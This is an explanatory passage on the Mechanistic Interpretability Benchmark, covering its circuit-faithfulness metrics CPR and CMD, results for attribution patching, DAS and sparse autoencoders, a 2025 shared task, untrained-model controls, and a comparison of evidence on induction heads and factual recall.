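If every study picks its own ablation, metric and task, nobody can tell whether a new method is better than an old one. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) fixed these choices in the public Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its language models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are the Mary-and-John sentences, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Each prompt comes with a fixed counterpart that supplies the replacement activations.

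The first track tests methods for finding circuits. It scores a circuit $C$ by

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the model does. Since a method can produce circuits of any size, the benchmark combines the scores of circuits $C_k$ that contain a share $k$ of the model's connections:

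$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

CPR is higher for circuits that do the task well, while CMD penalises any distance from the model. If a score of 1 matches the model, and circuits with up to 10% of the connections score 0.5 while larger ones score 1.2, CPR is 0.05 + 1.08 = 1.13 and CMD is 0.05 + 0.18 = 0.23. Outperforming the model raises CPR but counts as an error in CMD, so CMD is the measure to use when checking whether a circuit is true to the model.

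The best method overall was a version of attribution patching that scores connections and takes gradients at several points between the two prompts rather than at just one. Its CMD ranged from 0.00 to 0.22 across tasks and models, compared with 0.68 to 0.75 for circuits chosen at random. The method has an advantage over those that use averages, because the benchmark tests circuits with the same kind of replacement this method uses to find them.

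Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit for the Mary-and-John task. Here the score is the chance that a method ranks a true connection above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The variants of attribution patching that score connections got between 0.71 and 0.81, and those that score whole parts of the model got 0.30 and 0.62. Patching each connection separately, which measures exactly the effects that attribution patching estimates, scored only 0.28, although it had been among the best methods on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples, and that effects measured one connection at a time may not predict the effect of removing many.

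The second track tests how well methods find where a model represents a particular variable. In 17 + 25, the variable might be the carried 1. If a method has found it, patching in the value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The method's score is the share of such predictions that are correct.

DAS did best, as expected, since it trains on the variable in question. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the plain dimensions of the activation. When the variable was a city's continent, DAS averaged 75% across layers in Llama, plain dimensions 68% and autoencoder features 64%. No method found a convincing representation of the carried 1 in addition. Gemma's results were at chance, and Llama may add numbers in some other way.

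### Results since

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition later that year in which three teams used the benchmark to test eight methods for finding circuits. One team got the highest CPR on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 by averaging several methods' scores (2.43, compared with 1.85 for the earlier leader). Another team discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. This lowered CMD slightly on several tasks, but on the colour questions in Llama, CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for the earlier leader. The best methods now differ by about 0.01 on the older tasks, so those tasks are barely useful for ranking them.

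One team entered the second track with two versions of DAS that include a nonlinear step. These versions raised the average for continents in Llama from 75% to 83% and 84%, but the one tested on the carried 1 did no better than DAS (53% compared with 54%). Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough nonlinear map can find almost any variable, including one the model does not contain.

### Controls with nothing to find

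An untrained model is a natural control for that worry. Its weights are random and it has learned no mechanism, so any explanation a method finds there comes from the method or the data. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Adebayo and colleagues about a popular method that explains an image classifier's decision by highlighting the pixels behind it. The highlighted pixels did not depend on whether the classifier had been trained.

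Even in an untrained model, a probe may well read a token from a later layer, because random weights scramble the token's embedding without necessarily erasing it. The gap between the probe's scores on the trained and untrained models is therefore the informative measure. Elhelo and Geva used this kind of control for reading weights, setting their threshold partly by the scores of randomly initialised heads.

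The benchmark's random circuits are a different control. They come from a trained model and test whether a method picks better connections than chance would, but they can't show whether it would find an equally neat circuit in a model that has none. The nonlinear versions of DAS most need a control with an untrained model, since they could compute the variable themselves rather than finding it in the model.

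### Two cases across all the methods

Researchers have studied induction and factual recall with nearly every method in this field, so these two cases show how far the evidence from different methods agrees.

| Kind of evidence | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns | Heads attend to what followed an earlier copy of the current token | Patterns show a route from the subject, but not the fact |
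| Weights | One head stores the previous token; a later head matches it and copies | Some heads turn countries into capitals; MLP layers work as key-value memories |
| Removing and patching | Small models depend on induction heads; larger ones rely more on function-vector heads for tasks with examples | MLP layers at the subject come first and attention later, but the balance differs in Qwen |
| Changing the model | Keys that include the previous token let one-layer models learn from context | Edits succeed in many layers, whatever tracing says |
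| Features and neurons | The match can be a rhyme or a kind of name | Groups of neurons stand for "Texas" and "say a capital" |
| Theory | The basic mechanism needs two attention layers | Attention or MLP weights can each hold all the facts |

For induction, the first four kinds of evidence agree well in small models. They come from quite different operations, so they are unlikely to share an error. The features conflict with the usual definition of induction, which counts only identical tokens. The larger dispute is over how much in-context learning induction heads explain, and it depends partly on how one measures that ability.

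Patching, blocking attention and searching for necessary layers all suggest that a model recalls a fact by processing the subject early and then using attention at the end of the prompt. The results differ on where the fact is stored. Editing weights can't settle this, because an edit can override a fact stored elsewhere, and in theory either attention or MLP weights could store it. Feature graphs built with a cross-layer transcoder add another uncertainty, because the transcoder can reach the right answer in fewer steps than the model takes.

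Some of these disagreements may come from differences in the models studied rather than the methods used. Meng and colleagues traced facts in GPT-2 XL, Chughtai and colleagues added up contributions mostly in Pythia 2.8B, and Hochman and colleagues searched for necessary layers in Llama and Qwen. Running all three methods on the same facts in one model would show whether the methods themselves disagree.
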